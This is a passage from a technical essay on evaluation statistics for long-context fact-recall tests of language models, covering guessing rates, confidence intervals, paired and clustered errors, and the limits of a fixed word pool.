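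With these pools, some reasonable answers also count as wrong. "Bike" is a common word for a motorcycle, a surgeon is a doctor, and a journalist is a kind of writer. Because the answer can be any noun, a model can also get all four makes of car wrong by answering "car". Shuffling spreads these errors across positions, but they still lower the average, and a researcher who mistakes them for forgetting will underestimate the model.

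"Mercedes" is a given name as well as a car. This is probably harmless here, because the name isn't in the name pool and "Paul has a" makes the car the obvious reading. But if someone added Mercedes to the name pool, a list could contain both "Mercedes has a bike" and "Paul has a Mercedes", even if each pool passed its own check for repeats. The check therefore has to cover all the pools together. Even then, it won't catch names that are forms of each other, such as Peter and Pierre or John and Ivan, all four of which are in the name pool.

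Some occupations are stereotypically associated with one gender. Ten of Janik's names are usually given to men and ten to women, so random pairing makes the nurse a woman in half of all lists on average. Random pairing also keeps the stereotype from favouring one position in the list. The stereotype could still change average accuracy, because the advantage for "Mary is a nurse" may not equal the disadvantage for "Mark is a nurse".

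A simple remedy is to take all the answers from one narrow category, as Zhou did with foods, so that recalling the category does not help the model choose among them. Janik's cities come closer to this than his objects, although three are in the United States and two in Australia. Choosing one word from each of twenty categories would prevent confusion between similar words, but a model that recalled only the category would then answer every question correctly.

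### Guessing rates

Distinct answers also make it possible to work out how well a model could do by guessing. If a list has k different answers and a guesser knows them all but not who has which, a random choice is right with probability

1/k

Guessing at random from the listed words scores an average of 25% for four facts and 5% for twenty, if all the words are different. Always giving the same listed word does equally well on average, unless the list has duplicates. In a four-fact list where "guitar" appears twice, answering "guitar" every time scores 50%.

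The guessing rate matters when comparing lists of different lengths. Suppose a model truly recalls a fraction r of the facts and guesses among the k answers for the rest. Its accuracy is

A = r + (1 − r)/k

so that

r = (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

The same accuracy of 76% then means that the model recalls 68% of the facts in a four-fact list but about 75% in a 20-fact list.

This correction would be wrong for Janik's rule, because any noun in the vocabulary can be ranked first. A model that fails to recall the fact about Paul may rank "problem" first, which is never right, or a common listed word such as "dog", which is right for one person in each 20-fact list. Its guessing rate for such a list is therefore between zero and 5%, depending on how often its guesses are on the list.

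The models tested by Chattaraj and Raj almost never answered with a word from outside the list. Such words made up 0.9% of the errors on first values and 0.2% of those on latest values. About half of the errors were other values of the right category, and most of the rest were failures to give any value. But these models were answering explicit questions, so their errors are weak evidence of how a base model completes "Paul has a".

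Choosing the wrong guessing rate can make a result look better than it is. *Learning to Forget* (2026), which tests ways of helping models ignore outdated values, puts chance at about 0.2%. When two outdated values came before the current one, the best existing method it tested scored 18.0%. That is 90 times the stated chance rate, but picking at random among the three values for the item in question would score 33%.

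A designer can avoid the uncertainty by comparing only the probabilities of the k listed answers. If the pairing is random, a model with no information about it then scores 1/k on average, even if it gives "dog" a high probability for every name. This makes the test easier, since unlisted words such as "problem" and "car" are no longer possible answers. A designer who keeps Janik's open rule can instead measure the guessing rate by asking about people who aren't in the list. A five-fact list leaves 15 of his names unused, and the nouns that GPT-J ranks first for those names would show how often a guess matches a listed object.

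## Why mean accuracy can summarise binary recall

Janik's shuffled lists gave 150 right-or-wrong answers for each position, and he reported only their mean. He defended this by writing that for binary data accuracy "is already by itself a sufficient statistic". A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown quantity, given an assumed statistical model. The claim is correct for the accuracy at a single position, but it doesn't extend to the difference between two positions or the error of a whole-list average, which people often use a recall curve to judge.

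### The derivation

*On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922) calls a statistic sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the quantity of interest. Here that quantity is p, the probability of a correct answer at a given position. We assume for now that p is the same for every list and that the answers are independent.

Suppose five lists give the answers right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The probability of this sequence is

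p × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) = p³(1 − p)²

The sequence wrong, right, right, wrong, right has the same probability, because it has the same number of right answers. For n lists with S right answers, the probability of any particular sequence is

p^S × (1 − p)^(n − S)

This expression is the likelihood when read as a function of p. It depends on the answers only through S, so two sequences with the same S have the same likelihood at every value of p. Given S, all sequences with that many right answers are equally probable, whatever p is. If we know that 114 of 150 answers were right, we learn nothing more about p by finding out which lists the right answers came from.

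The mean is S/n, so it carries the same information as S if the reader also knows n. Without n, the reader can't tell how strongly the result favours one value of p over another. A model that gets 19 of 25 answers right and one that gets 114 of 150 right both score 76%. The first result is about four times as probable if p is 76% as it is if p is 60%, while the second is about 5,200 times as probable.

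The standard deviation of the individual answers would also add no information, because if a fraction m of the answers are 1 and the rest are 0, their variance is always m(1 − m). With more than two possible scores, the mean doesn't determine the variance. In the needle test, which is graded from 1 to 5, an average of 3 could come from a model that always earned 3 or from one that earned 1 half the time and 5 the other half.

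### How precise the mean is

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed mean and p. For independent binary answers it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% margin is about 1.96 times as large. The margin is widest when p is 0.5:

| Answers at a position | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | ±18 points |
| 150 | 4.1 points | ±8 points |
| 1,070 | 1.5 points | ±3 points |

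Janik's five seeds therefore reduced the margin of error from 18 points to 8. Halving it again would take 600 lists, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of lists.

These margins apply to one position at a time, but a reader looking at a whole curve will notice its highest and lowest points. If a model were right half the time at each of 20 positions, and errors at different positions were unrelated, a test with 150 lists would still typically show a gap of about 15 percentage points between the best and worst positions. A single bump in the middle of Janik's curve therefore deserves little attention, although chance is much less likely to produce a dip across ten neighbouring positions.

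The usual margin of error is unreliable when accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. If all 150 answers are right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still get other questions wrong. If 147 are right, the 95% interval runs from 95.8% to an impossible 100.2%.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the problem also occurs at less extreme accuracies and in larger samples. With n = 100, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value 95.2% of the time if p is 0.106 but only 91.1% of the time if p is 0.107. With p = 0.5, it contains the true value 95.1% of the time at n = 17 but only 91.9% at n = 40. The number of right answers must be a whole number, so a small change in n or p can mean that the interval for one fairly likely result no longer contains the true value.

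One remedy that Brown and colleagues recommend for n above 40 is to add two right and two wrong answers before using the ordinary formula. For 147 out of 150, this gives an interval of 94.0 to 99.6%. Another is the Wilson interval, which includes every p that is compatible with the observed mean when the standard error is calculated from p itself. If all n answers are right, its lower end is

n/(n + 1.96²)

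which is 97.5% for 150 lists and 88.6% for 30.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, made the same case for tests of language models. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the ordinary margin when samples are large. In simulations with accuracies drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, ordinary 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that initially treats all values of p as equally plausible. The choice makes little difference for a position with 150 answers and accuracy near 76%, but it matters at the start and end of an easy list, where a model may get every answer right.

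### When some names are harder

The derivation assumed that p is the same for every list, but a list that starts with Ivan may be harder at position 1 than one that starts with Ann. GPT-J is also deterministic under Janik's scoring, so it always gets a particular list right or always gets it wrong, rather than having a 76% chance of success.

The randomness comes from the shuffling. Twenty names and twenty objects can form (20!)², or about 6 × 10^36, different lists. For position 1, GPT-J gives the right answer on some fraction p of these lists. Each of the 150 shuffles picks a list at random, so the 150 answers are independent and each has probability p of being right. Ivan's difficulty affects the value of p, but p is still the same for every answer.

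The model that never recalls one name and gets 80% of the others right has the same distribution of answers at a position as a model with a 76% chance of recalling each name. The 150 answers alone can't distinguish the two, but estimating average accuracy over the word pool doesn't require distinguishing them. Janik's claim therefore holds despite the objection. It depends on independent shuffles, though, and applies only to average accuracy over his words, not to how the model would do with others.

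Under exact counterbalancing, the names at a position are planned, so the trials have different, fixed probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, with an average of p̄. If the answers are independent, the variance of the number right is

n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term is the chance variation that the design removes, which is why exact balance lowered the standard error from about 3.5 to 3.2 points in the example with the bad name.

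Even with random shuffling, accuracy is sufficient only if the data consist of the 150 right-or-wrong answers alone. A researcher who also knows the names has more information. If the bad name happened to reach a position 13 times, the mean there is probably too low, and weighting every name equally would correct it. Janik's mean does not use the names, but the loss is small, since reweighting in this example would reduce the standard error only from about 3.5 to 3.4 points.

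Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance arises when a model gives different answers to the same question, while data variance comes from the choice of questions. Wang criticises evaluations that repeat a fixed set of questions and so measure only prediction variance. Janik's test has no prediction variance, so the whole 8-point margin comes from the choice of lists, and only more lists can reduce it.

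### Comparing two positions

A recall curve is mostly interesting for its differences. Suppose accuracy is 80% at position 1 and 70% at position 10, each from the same 150 lists. The difference is 10 points, but its error depends on how often the two answers succeed and fail together. Here are three possible sets of results, all with the same two means:

| Both right | Only position 1 right | Only position 10 right | Neither right | Difference, with 95% interval |
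|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 18 | 3 | 27 | 10 points (4.2 to 15.8) |
| 84 | 36 | 21 | 9 | 10 points (0.3 to 19.7) |
| 75 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 10 points (−1.2 to 21.2) |

In the first row, some lists are hard throughout and others are easy throughout. This shared difficulty cancels when we subtract the score at one position from the score at the other. In the second row, the answers at the two positions are unrelated. In the third, success at one position tends to go with failure at the other, so the same 10-point gap could plausibly be due to chance.

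If b lists are right only at position 1 and c only at position 10, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Let b be the number of lists answered correctly only at the first of two positions, and c the number answered correctly only at the second. Lists with both answers right or both wrong affect the comparison only by counting towards n, the total number of lists. Accuracy at each position gives the difference b − c but not the sum b + c, so the two means are not enough to tell how uncertain their difference is. Anyone who has only Janik's published curve must treat the positions as unrelated or guess how they are related.

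In a recall test, a run of similar objects could make a whole list harder, which would raise the correlation between outcomes in the same list. In lists that use the entire pool, each hard word can fill only one position, which slightly lowers the correlation.

The same calculation applies to two models tested on the same lists. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models near 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant at the usual threshold, while a paired one needs about 8. Also averaging many sampled answers to each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points, but that doesn't help in a deterministic recall test.

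Pairing also affects how many lists a researcher needs. From Miller's formula, the number required to detect a true difference of d in 80% of experiments, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms, is about

n = 7.85 × V/d²

where V is the variance of the difference within a single list. For a 10-point difference, this gives about 100 lists if the results resemble the first row of the table and 290 if they resemble the second. Janik's 150 would be enough in one case and too few in the other.

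In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and he bases his advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions on this result. His formula is correct, but the calculation contains a mistake. With the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes, V should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 730.

Twenty positions form 190 pairs, so a researcher who tests every pair at the 5% level should expect nine or ten significant differences even if the true curve is flat. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem for several language models by fitting one statistical model to all the scores, and shows that the paired test is a special case of this method. For a recall curve, it would make sense to choose one or two comparisons in advance,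 such as the first three positions against the middle six, and test only those.

Published rankings often don't account for these points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined two sets of leaderboard results, including those for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. After adjusting for pairing, multiple comparisons and dependence between related questions, it found that many of the gaps between neighbouring models were too small to resolve with the number of questions used.

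### Averaging over whole lists

Janik's results on filler and interference are averages over all the facts in a list. They rest on 30 lists per condition, since he added the extra seeds only when he measured accuracy by position. With 10 facts per list, each average contains 300 answers. If accuracy is 60%, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4/300) ≈ 2.8 points

This is correct only if the ten answers from one list are no more alike than answers from different lists. If some lists are easier than others, the ten answers partly repeat the same information. Statisticians call such data clustered. When every cluster has m answers with an average correlation of ρ between them, the standard error grows by a factor of

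√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten facts and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is √1.9 ≈ 1.38, and the error rises from 2.8 to 3.9 points. The 300 answers then give about as much precision as 158 independent ones.

Nobody has published this correlation for Janik's lists, so 0.1 is only an illustration. Correlations in other tests of language models range widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated them for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of the same school maths problem. A third value follows from errors that Miller reported for MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in ten languages. The table applies each correlation to 30 lists of 10 facts at 60% accuracy.

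| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Standard error | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 0 | 2.8 points | 300 |
| Tasks from one software project | 0.037 | 3.3 points | 225 |
| Assumed for a recall list | 0.1 | 3.9 points | 158 |
| Translations of one maths problem | 0.28 | 5.3 points | 85 |
| Variants of one maths problem | 0.74 | 7.8 points | 39 |

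Facts in a shuffled list have different names and different answers, so they are probably less alike than ten versions of one maths problem. Their correlation can be slightly negative. In 20-fact lists that use the full pool, the name that a model never recalls lowers every list's score by exactly one, so the scores vary less than they would by chance. In that case, the ordinary formula overstates the error of the overall average by about 10%.

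A researcher doesn't need to know the correlation to get the right error. If all lists have the same length, it is enough to work out the accuracy of each list, take the standard deviation of those 30 numbers and divide it by √30. Miller gives a more general formula for clusters of unequal size, which adds up the products of the deviations within each cluster:

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

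The sum is over all pairs of different answers i and j from the same cluster, counted in both orders, and s̄ is the overall mean. If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, where 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, accounting for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage. The size of the correction depends on how many answers each cluster contains and how alike they are, and a recall test could fall anywhere in this range.

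Some later papers use the correction. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break European law, built 600 requests by rewording 60 originals and reports both ordinary and clustered intervals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping all wordings of each question together. It also cites a 2026 finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

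Other researchers have found limits to Miller's approach. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals still contained the true accuracy too rarely when there was little data. A Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own difficulty did better. Qiu found that the number of clusters can matter more than the number of questions. Scores from repeated samples of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, 95% intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time, because 10 clusters are too few to estimate reliably how much clusters vary.

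Thirty lists are enough to avoid the worst of this, but spreading a fixed number of queries over more lists is still better. Suppose a researcher can run 300 queries and the correlation is 0.1. Querying all ten facts in each of 30 lists gives a standard error of 3.9 points, while querying five randomly chosen facts in each of 60 ten-fact lists gives 3.3. The second design doesn't make the task easier, because the lists are the same length.

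Clustering doesn't affect the error at a single position, because each list contributes only one answer there. It does affect the error when a researcher averages several positions, for example to compare the start of the list with the middle. For that comparison, the researcher can calculate the difference within each list and treat the 150 differences as the data, which accounts for both pairing and clustering.

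### What the mean discards

A statistic is sufficient only relative to a model of the data. Fisher treated choosing that model as a separate problem from estimating its parameters, and said that researchers could test afterwards whether the choice was adequate. The mean is the best summary of p if the answers are independent and p is constant, but it can't be used to test those assumptions, because the same mean can occur when they are false.

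Suppose a bug makes all five seeds produce the same shuffles. The researcher then has 30 different lists, each repeated five times. Accuracy might still be 76%, and the formula for 150 answers would give a margin of about 7 points, when the correct margin is about 15. The researcher couldn't detect the repetition from the mean, but could see it in the individual records, where each of the 30 prompts appears five times.

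Or suppose a company updates a language model halfway through a test, and the model gets 68 of the first 75 lists right and 46 of the last 75. The total of 114, or 76%, describes neither version of the model. If p had been constant, every arrangement of 114 right answers among 150 lists would have been equally probable, and a split as uneven as 68 to 46 would be more than four standard deviations from an even one. The order of the answers therefore gives no information about the value of p if p is constant, but it can show that p changed.

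The mean also doesn't show which words the model fails on. In Janik's 20-fact lists, every name appears once per list, so 150 lists give 150 answers about Ivan across all positions. That is enough to measure each name's average accuracy to within about 7 points if it is near 76%, and to identify a name the model always fails on. But Ivan appears only seven or eight times at any one position, which is too few to study how the model handles that name there.

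Wrong answers are also useful, because answers that all score zero can have different causes. A model that completes "Paul has a" with "bike", which is Ann's object, has used the list but confused two people, while a model that answers "problem" may not have used the list at all. If most errors near the middle of the list are objects from neighbouring facts, the model probably has trouble telling positions apart, and a designer could test that directly. If most are common nouns from outside the list, the scoring rule may cause part of the drop in accuracy there.

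Janik's accuracy is sufficient for the 150 binary answers, but GPT-J also produced a probability for every noun. Miller shows how much precision a score can lose by ignoring such probabilities. If a model's probabilities of the correct answer to true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12. Counting only whether the right answer ranks first raises the variance to 1/4, so the binary score needs three times as many questions for the same standard error.

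This doesn't make Janik's scoring a mistake, because the two scores measure different things. In another of Miller's examples, the right answer has an average probability of 67% but ranks first 75% of the time. A researcher who wants to know how often the model would pick the right noun should use the ranking. The probabilities are still worth recording, since they can show a small effect of position that the ranking misses.

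### A small difference at every list length

Janik repeated the whole list before the query, with filler between the two copies, and found that GPT-J recalled slightly more if the second copy had the facts in a new order. He conceded that the difference was small but argued that it was real, because it had the same sign at every list length above 7, and random fluctuations should have produced differences of varying sign.

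This is an informal sign test, and it would be strong evidence if each list length had its own independent shuffles. Suppose he compared every length from 8 to 20. That makes 13 comparisons. If the new order had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to favour either order, and the chance that all 13 would agree is

2 × (1/2)^13 = 1/4,096

The argument weakens if the lengths share shuffles. Janik made shorter lists by keeping only some of the shuffled facts. If he used the same seeds for every length, a nine-fact list could be the eight-fact list with one more fact at the end. Shuffles that happened to favour the new order at length 8 would then tend to favour it at length 9 too. Janik doesn't report whether he drew new shuffles for each length.

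The effect of sharing can be large. If the chance errors at any two lengths have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that all 13 differences have the same sign rises from 1 in 4,096 to 1 in 7. For k differences with this correlation, the probability is 2/(k + 1). With a correlation close to 1, the 13 comparisons would provide little more evidence than a single comparison.

The cut-off at 7 is another weakness, because Janik seems to have chosen it after seeing the results. A researcher who can choose where to start counting will find runs of the same sign more often than the formula predicts. There may still be a good reason for the cut-off, since short lists are easier and leave less room for improvement.

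A better test would use the individual answers to calculate how much the new order improved recall for each of the 30 shuffles, averaged over all list lengths. It would then compare the mean of these 30 results with their standard error. This works even if all the lengths share shuffles, because each shuffle counts only once. Janik's small difference may well be real, but the pattern of signs isn't enough to show that it is.

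### What to publish

A recall curve should be reported with the number of lists and an interval at each position. For averages over whole lists, Miller recommends giving the number of clusters as well as the number of questions. For example, "60% (standard error 3.9, from 300 answers in 30 lists)" shows that the researcher has allowed for clustering. If the main finding is a difference, such as better recall at the start than in the middle, the difference should have its own interval. Readers can't work out that interval from the ones at the two positions, as the three sets of results with the same means showed.

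If a report gives the accuracy on a binary test and the number of questions, n, adding the ordinary standard error only saves readers a calculation. Wang makes this complaint about Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, which gives unpaired errors in many tables. He asks leaderboard operators to release the result for every question so that others can make paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues note that an analyst who has only the averages must treat two models' results as independent, even when both models answered the same questions.

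For a fact-recall test, the equivalent is one row for each query, with these entries:

- the seed, the number of the list and its length
- the position of the fact, its name and its correct answer
- the model's top-ranked answer and whether it was right
- the probabilities of the correct answer and the top-ranked one

A separate file should contain the full text of each list, so that others can check which words were next to each other. Janik's main experiment with 20-fact lists would need only 3,000 rows per relation. He published his code, so other researchers can rebuild the test, but they have to run GPT-J again to find out which names it missed or what it answered instead.

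The free Python library *evalci* (2026) can already compute the right statistics from such a table. It takes the per-question results that evaluation programs normally produce and returns confidence intervals, significance tests and corrected comparisons of several models. For a recall test, the table needs the column that identifies the list, because without it neither a person nor a program can group the answers by list.

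## What permuting a fixed word pool cannot control

Janik's 150 lists are permutations of the same 20 first names. They give each position a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, but that margin applies only to GPT-J's recall of facts built from those names. With 15,000 lists, it would shrink to less than one point, and Janik still wouldn't know how well GPT-J recalls facts built from other names.

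### Clark's argument and the replies

The psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem in his 1973 paper "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", using an example that Coleman had proposed in 1964. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the example and applies the argument to claims about GPT-4. In the example, an experimenter suspects that nouns score higher than verbs on some measure, such as reaction time. He picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests them on many people and finds a significant difference. A second experimenter picks other nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction.

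The two experimenters could get different results without any arithmetical mistake, because one happened to draw slow nouns and the other fast ones. Nouns differ among themselves, as do verbs, so testing more people made each result more certain only for the words in that experiment. In statistical terms, both experimenters treated the words as a fixed effect, as if no other nouns and verbs existed, but then drew a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. That conclusion requires treating the words as a random effect, a sample from a larger set. According to the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing*, Clark thought that "almost everyone" who studied language experimentally had made this mistake.

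In a recall test, the shuffled lists play the role of participants. Using more lists makes the result more certain for the 20 names, just as using more participants did for the nouns and verbs.

Clark's remedy was a significance test that allows for both sources of chance. Researchers already calculated a statistic F₁, which treats the people as a sample, and could calculate F₂, which treats the words as one. A larger F is stronger evidence of a real difference. Clark combined the two:

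min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

Suppose F₁ and F₂ are both 6 and the threshold for significance is about 4. Each passes on its own, but min F′ is 3. Many researchers later reported just F₁ and F₂, a practice that *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) considers less adequate than Clark's.

Simulations in Forster and Dickinson's 1976 paper, *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, supported Clark's diagnosis. In extreme cases, using F₁ or F₂ alone could produce false alarms at ten or more times the intended rate, so a test meant to give them 5% of the time would give them at least half the time. But Clark's remedy, min F′, was very conservative when the words hardly differed, so it could miss real effects.

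The most relevant reply for recall tests is Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen's *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999). They pointed out that experimenters often match or counterbalance their words instead of drawing them at random for each condition, and argued that a separate analysis by words is then unnecessary. Janik's shuffling does much the same, since each name has an equal chance of reaching every position. This is a good defence of comparing positions, provided that a hard name is about equally hard in every position, but it doesn't justify applying the average score to names outside the pool.

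*Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) showed how to replace the separate tests with one statistical model of all the individual answers, with terms for both people and words. The data needn't be balanced. *DEPART* (2026) uses this approach for seven language models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, with extra terms for pairs such as a particular model and language. The method pulls estimates towards zero where the data are sparse. A recall test could treat names and answer words in the same way.

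Better analysis can't make up for having few words. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain-scanning experiments, points out that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, but many accept the equivalent comparison of pictures or words.

### The error that more lists cannot remove

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate average recall for a large population of names, and draws W of them at random. If recall rates vary between names with a standard deviation of s, and the researcher runs n shuffled lists, the standard error at one position is approximately

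√(s²/W + p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the mean accuracy. The second term is the familiar binomial error, which shrinks as the number of lists grows. The first term depends only on the names. With a standard deviation of 15 points and 20 names, its contribution is

15/√20 ≈ 3.4 points

however many lists the researcher runs. The table shows both parts for an accuracy of 76%, in percentage points.

| Names in the pool | Lists | Error from the choice of names | Error from the number of lists | Combined error |
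|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 600 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 15,000 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 150 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 600 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

With 150 lists, drawing from 200 names instead of 20 reduces the error slightly more than quadrupling the number of lists would, and it needs no extra computation.

The 15 points are an assumption, but not an extravagant one. A single name that the model never recalls, among 19 that it recalls 80% of the time, would produce a standard deviation of about 17 points. A researcher who has kept the individual answers can estimate the figure. In 150 lists of 20 facts, each name gets 150 answers, so its measured accuracy has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. If the 20 measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 15.4 points, the real differences between names account for about

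√(15.4² − 3.5²) ≈ 15.0 points

Answer words add the same kind of error. If 20 objects vary as much as the 20 names, the error that more lists can't remove rises from 3.4 to 4.7 points.

The formula also assumes that the researcher drew the names at random, but Janik did not. He needed words that GPT-J's tokenizer keeps whole, which tend to be common. If common names are easier to recall, his average is too high for names in general, and the formula doesn't account for this bias. The choice of pool can matter. When Zhou switched to a separate pool of names and foods, the success rate in Qwen fell by 8.5 points.

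None of this is an error if the researcher makes no claim beyond the pool. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* likewise notes that treating the materials as fixed is sometimes harmless in psychology. The binomial error is enough for the claim "GPT-J recalled 76% of facts built from these words", but the broader claim "GPT-J recalls 76% of simple facts about people" requires both parts of the error and a better sample of names.

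### Why differences between positions suffer less

Most of Janik's conclusions concern the shape of the curve, and there the small pool does less damage. The sum used so far, with effects of position, name, answer and pair, assumes that a word is equally easy or hard everywhere. To drop that assumption for names, we can write the accuracy for name w at position i as

a(i) + n(w) + d(i, w)

where d(i, w) is an interaction, the amount by which this name is unusually easy or hard at this position. The answer words would need a similar term. If every name appears equally often at positions 1 and 10, the difference in average accuracy between them is

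a(1) − a(10) + the average over names of [d(1, w) − d(10, w)]

The constant effect n(w) has cancelled, so a name that is equally hard at every position does not change the shape of the curve. But if the name Ivan lowers recall by 30 points only in the middle, the dip for a 20-name pool becomes 1.5 points deeper. If five of the 20 names had this effect, the dip would deepen by 7.5 points, while another pool might contain no such names. Neither random permutation nor a perfect Latin square would reveal the problem, because both average over whichever names are in the pool.

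If the interactions at different positions are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points, the choice of 20 names adds an error of

5 × √(2/20) ≈ 1.6 points

to the difference. That is small beside the sampling error of about 5 points for a difference measured with 150 lists. It would start to dominate in a test with several thousand lists.

The ceiling effect makes some interaction between name and position almost inevitable. If moving a fact to the middle of the list halves the odds of recalling it, a name with 50% accuracy at the start falls to 33%, while one with 95% accuracy falls only to about 90%. A pool of easy names will therefore produce a flatter accuracy curve than a pool of hard ones.

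The statistical analysis should allow for interactions between word and position too. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) argue that a mixed model should let the effect of the condition under study, here position, vary by word wherever the design allows. The worked example in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives each item only a constant effect, but the paper advises adding varying effects if the condition changes within items. Without varying effects, the analysis treats repeated tests of the same 20 names as if they were evidence about new names.

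### Materials that change the curve

Dai, Pechi and colleagues (2024), in *DENIAHL*, found that the type of characters in a list affected which positions a model recalled worst. They gave LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from 2023, lists of 50 pairs of random 32-character strings. The model saw the first string of one pair and had to supply its partner. With strings of digits, recall was worst in the middle of the list, whereas with strings of letters it was good at the start and worst at the end. When the letter strings were 64 characters long, recall was nearly perfect for the earliest pairs but fell almost to zero by around the twentieth.

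Each condition used 50 newly generated lists, so one unlucky string can't explain the result. Prompt length is also an unlikely explanation. Dai and colleagues had to omit 64-digit strings because they exceeded the model's input limit, which suggests that digits took up more tokens than letters. The model showed both primacy and recency with digits but only primacy with letters. Like each of Coleman's two experimenters, a researcher who tested only one of these materials would have reached a conclusion that was right for that material but not for the other.

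Both strings in a pair changed type together, so the study can't show whether the query string or the answer string made the difference. The same model produced a U-shaped curve on an older test with random identifiers that mix digits and letters, while 32-character identifiers in Dai and colleagues' own lists produced a curve that stayed low at the end. GPT-3.5 made almost no errors with pure digits or pure letters, so its results couldn't show such an effect. Random strings are also very unlike first names. The study is good evidence that the material can change a curve's shape, but a poor guide to how much Janik's curve would change with other names.

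In the Mamba experiment by Airlangga and colleagues, using the same verb in every fact deepened the dip but left the curve U-shaped. They attribute the deeper dip to the effect of repetition on a gate that Mamba computes for each token, shifting it towards faster forgetting.

A repeated verb appears at every position in every list, so shuffling the names and objects could not have shown that part of the dip depended on it. Janik's lists repeat "has a", "is a" or "lives in" in this way. GPT-J is a transformer and has no such gate, so varied verbs might affect it differently, but only a test that uses them could show that.

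### Fresh names and larger pools

The direct remedy is to use more words. *NEEDLECHAIN* (Moon and Lim, 2025) takes names from a US government list of baby names and selects new ones for each test item. In a typical item, one person received $1,600 last week, another earns twice as much, a third earns half as much as the second, and so on. The model must work out the salary of the last person in the chain.

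Moon and Lim used each selection of names in several versions of the item, with the sentences in the order of the reasoning, in reverse order or in random order. With 20 sentences, GPT-4o answered 98.0% of the forward chains correctly, 88.5% of the mixed chains and 78.5% of the backward chains. Every version used the same names, so the gaps can't be explained by a selection that was equally hard in all of them. Each figure also averages over 200 items, which limits the effect of a name that is hard in only one version. The longest chains include 200 people, so the pool must contain at least 200 names. With the 15-point spread assumed above, the choice of names would leave an error of at most 1.1 points.

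Using fresh names makes it harder to identify which names affect the results. Janik's design gives 150 answers per name, whereas a very large pool may give one or none. Names from a baby-name list also still carry real-world associations, and the list covers only names that are common in one country.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* and generated whole biographies. Their benchmark, LongBioBench, combines 100 first names, 100 middle names and 100 last names into a million possible full names. Each person gets a random birthdate, birthplace, hobby, university, subject and city of work. The pools include 500 universities and 300 cities, and each test has 800 items. Two models that saw the questions without the biographies failed the task, so guesses from prior knowledge contribute little to the scores.

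The million full names are not independent, because they share only 100 first names. If recall depended mainly on the first name, the effective sample would be 100 names, and the choice of names would leave an error of 1.5 points. Repeating first names also changes the task. The longest prompts contain about 1,250 biographies, so on average more than 12 people share each first name. The model then has to use the whole name to find the right person, which Janik's test never required.

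A wide range of answers can help reveal interactions between model and answer type that a narrow pool would hide. Several models, including Qwen2.5-7B and an InternLM model, did best when the answer was a birthdate, while a long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B performed more evenly across answer types. A test that asked only for dates would therefore give some models an advantage.

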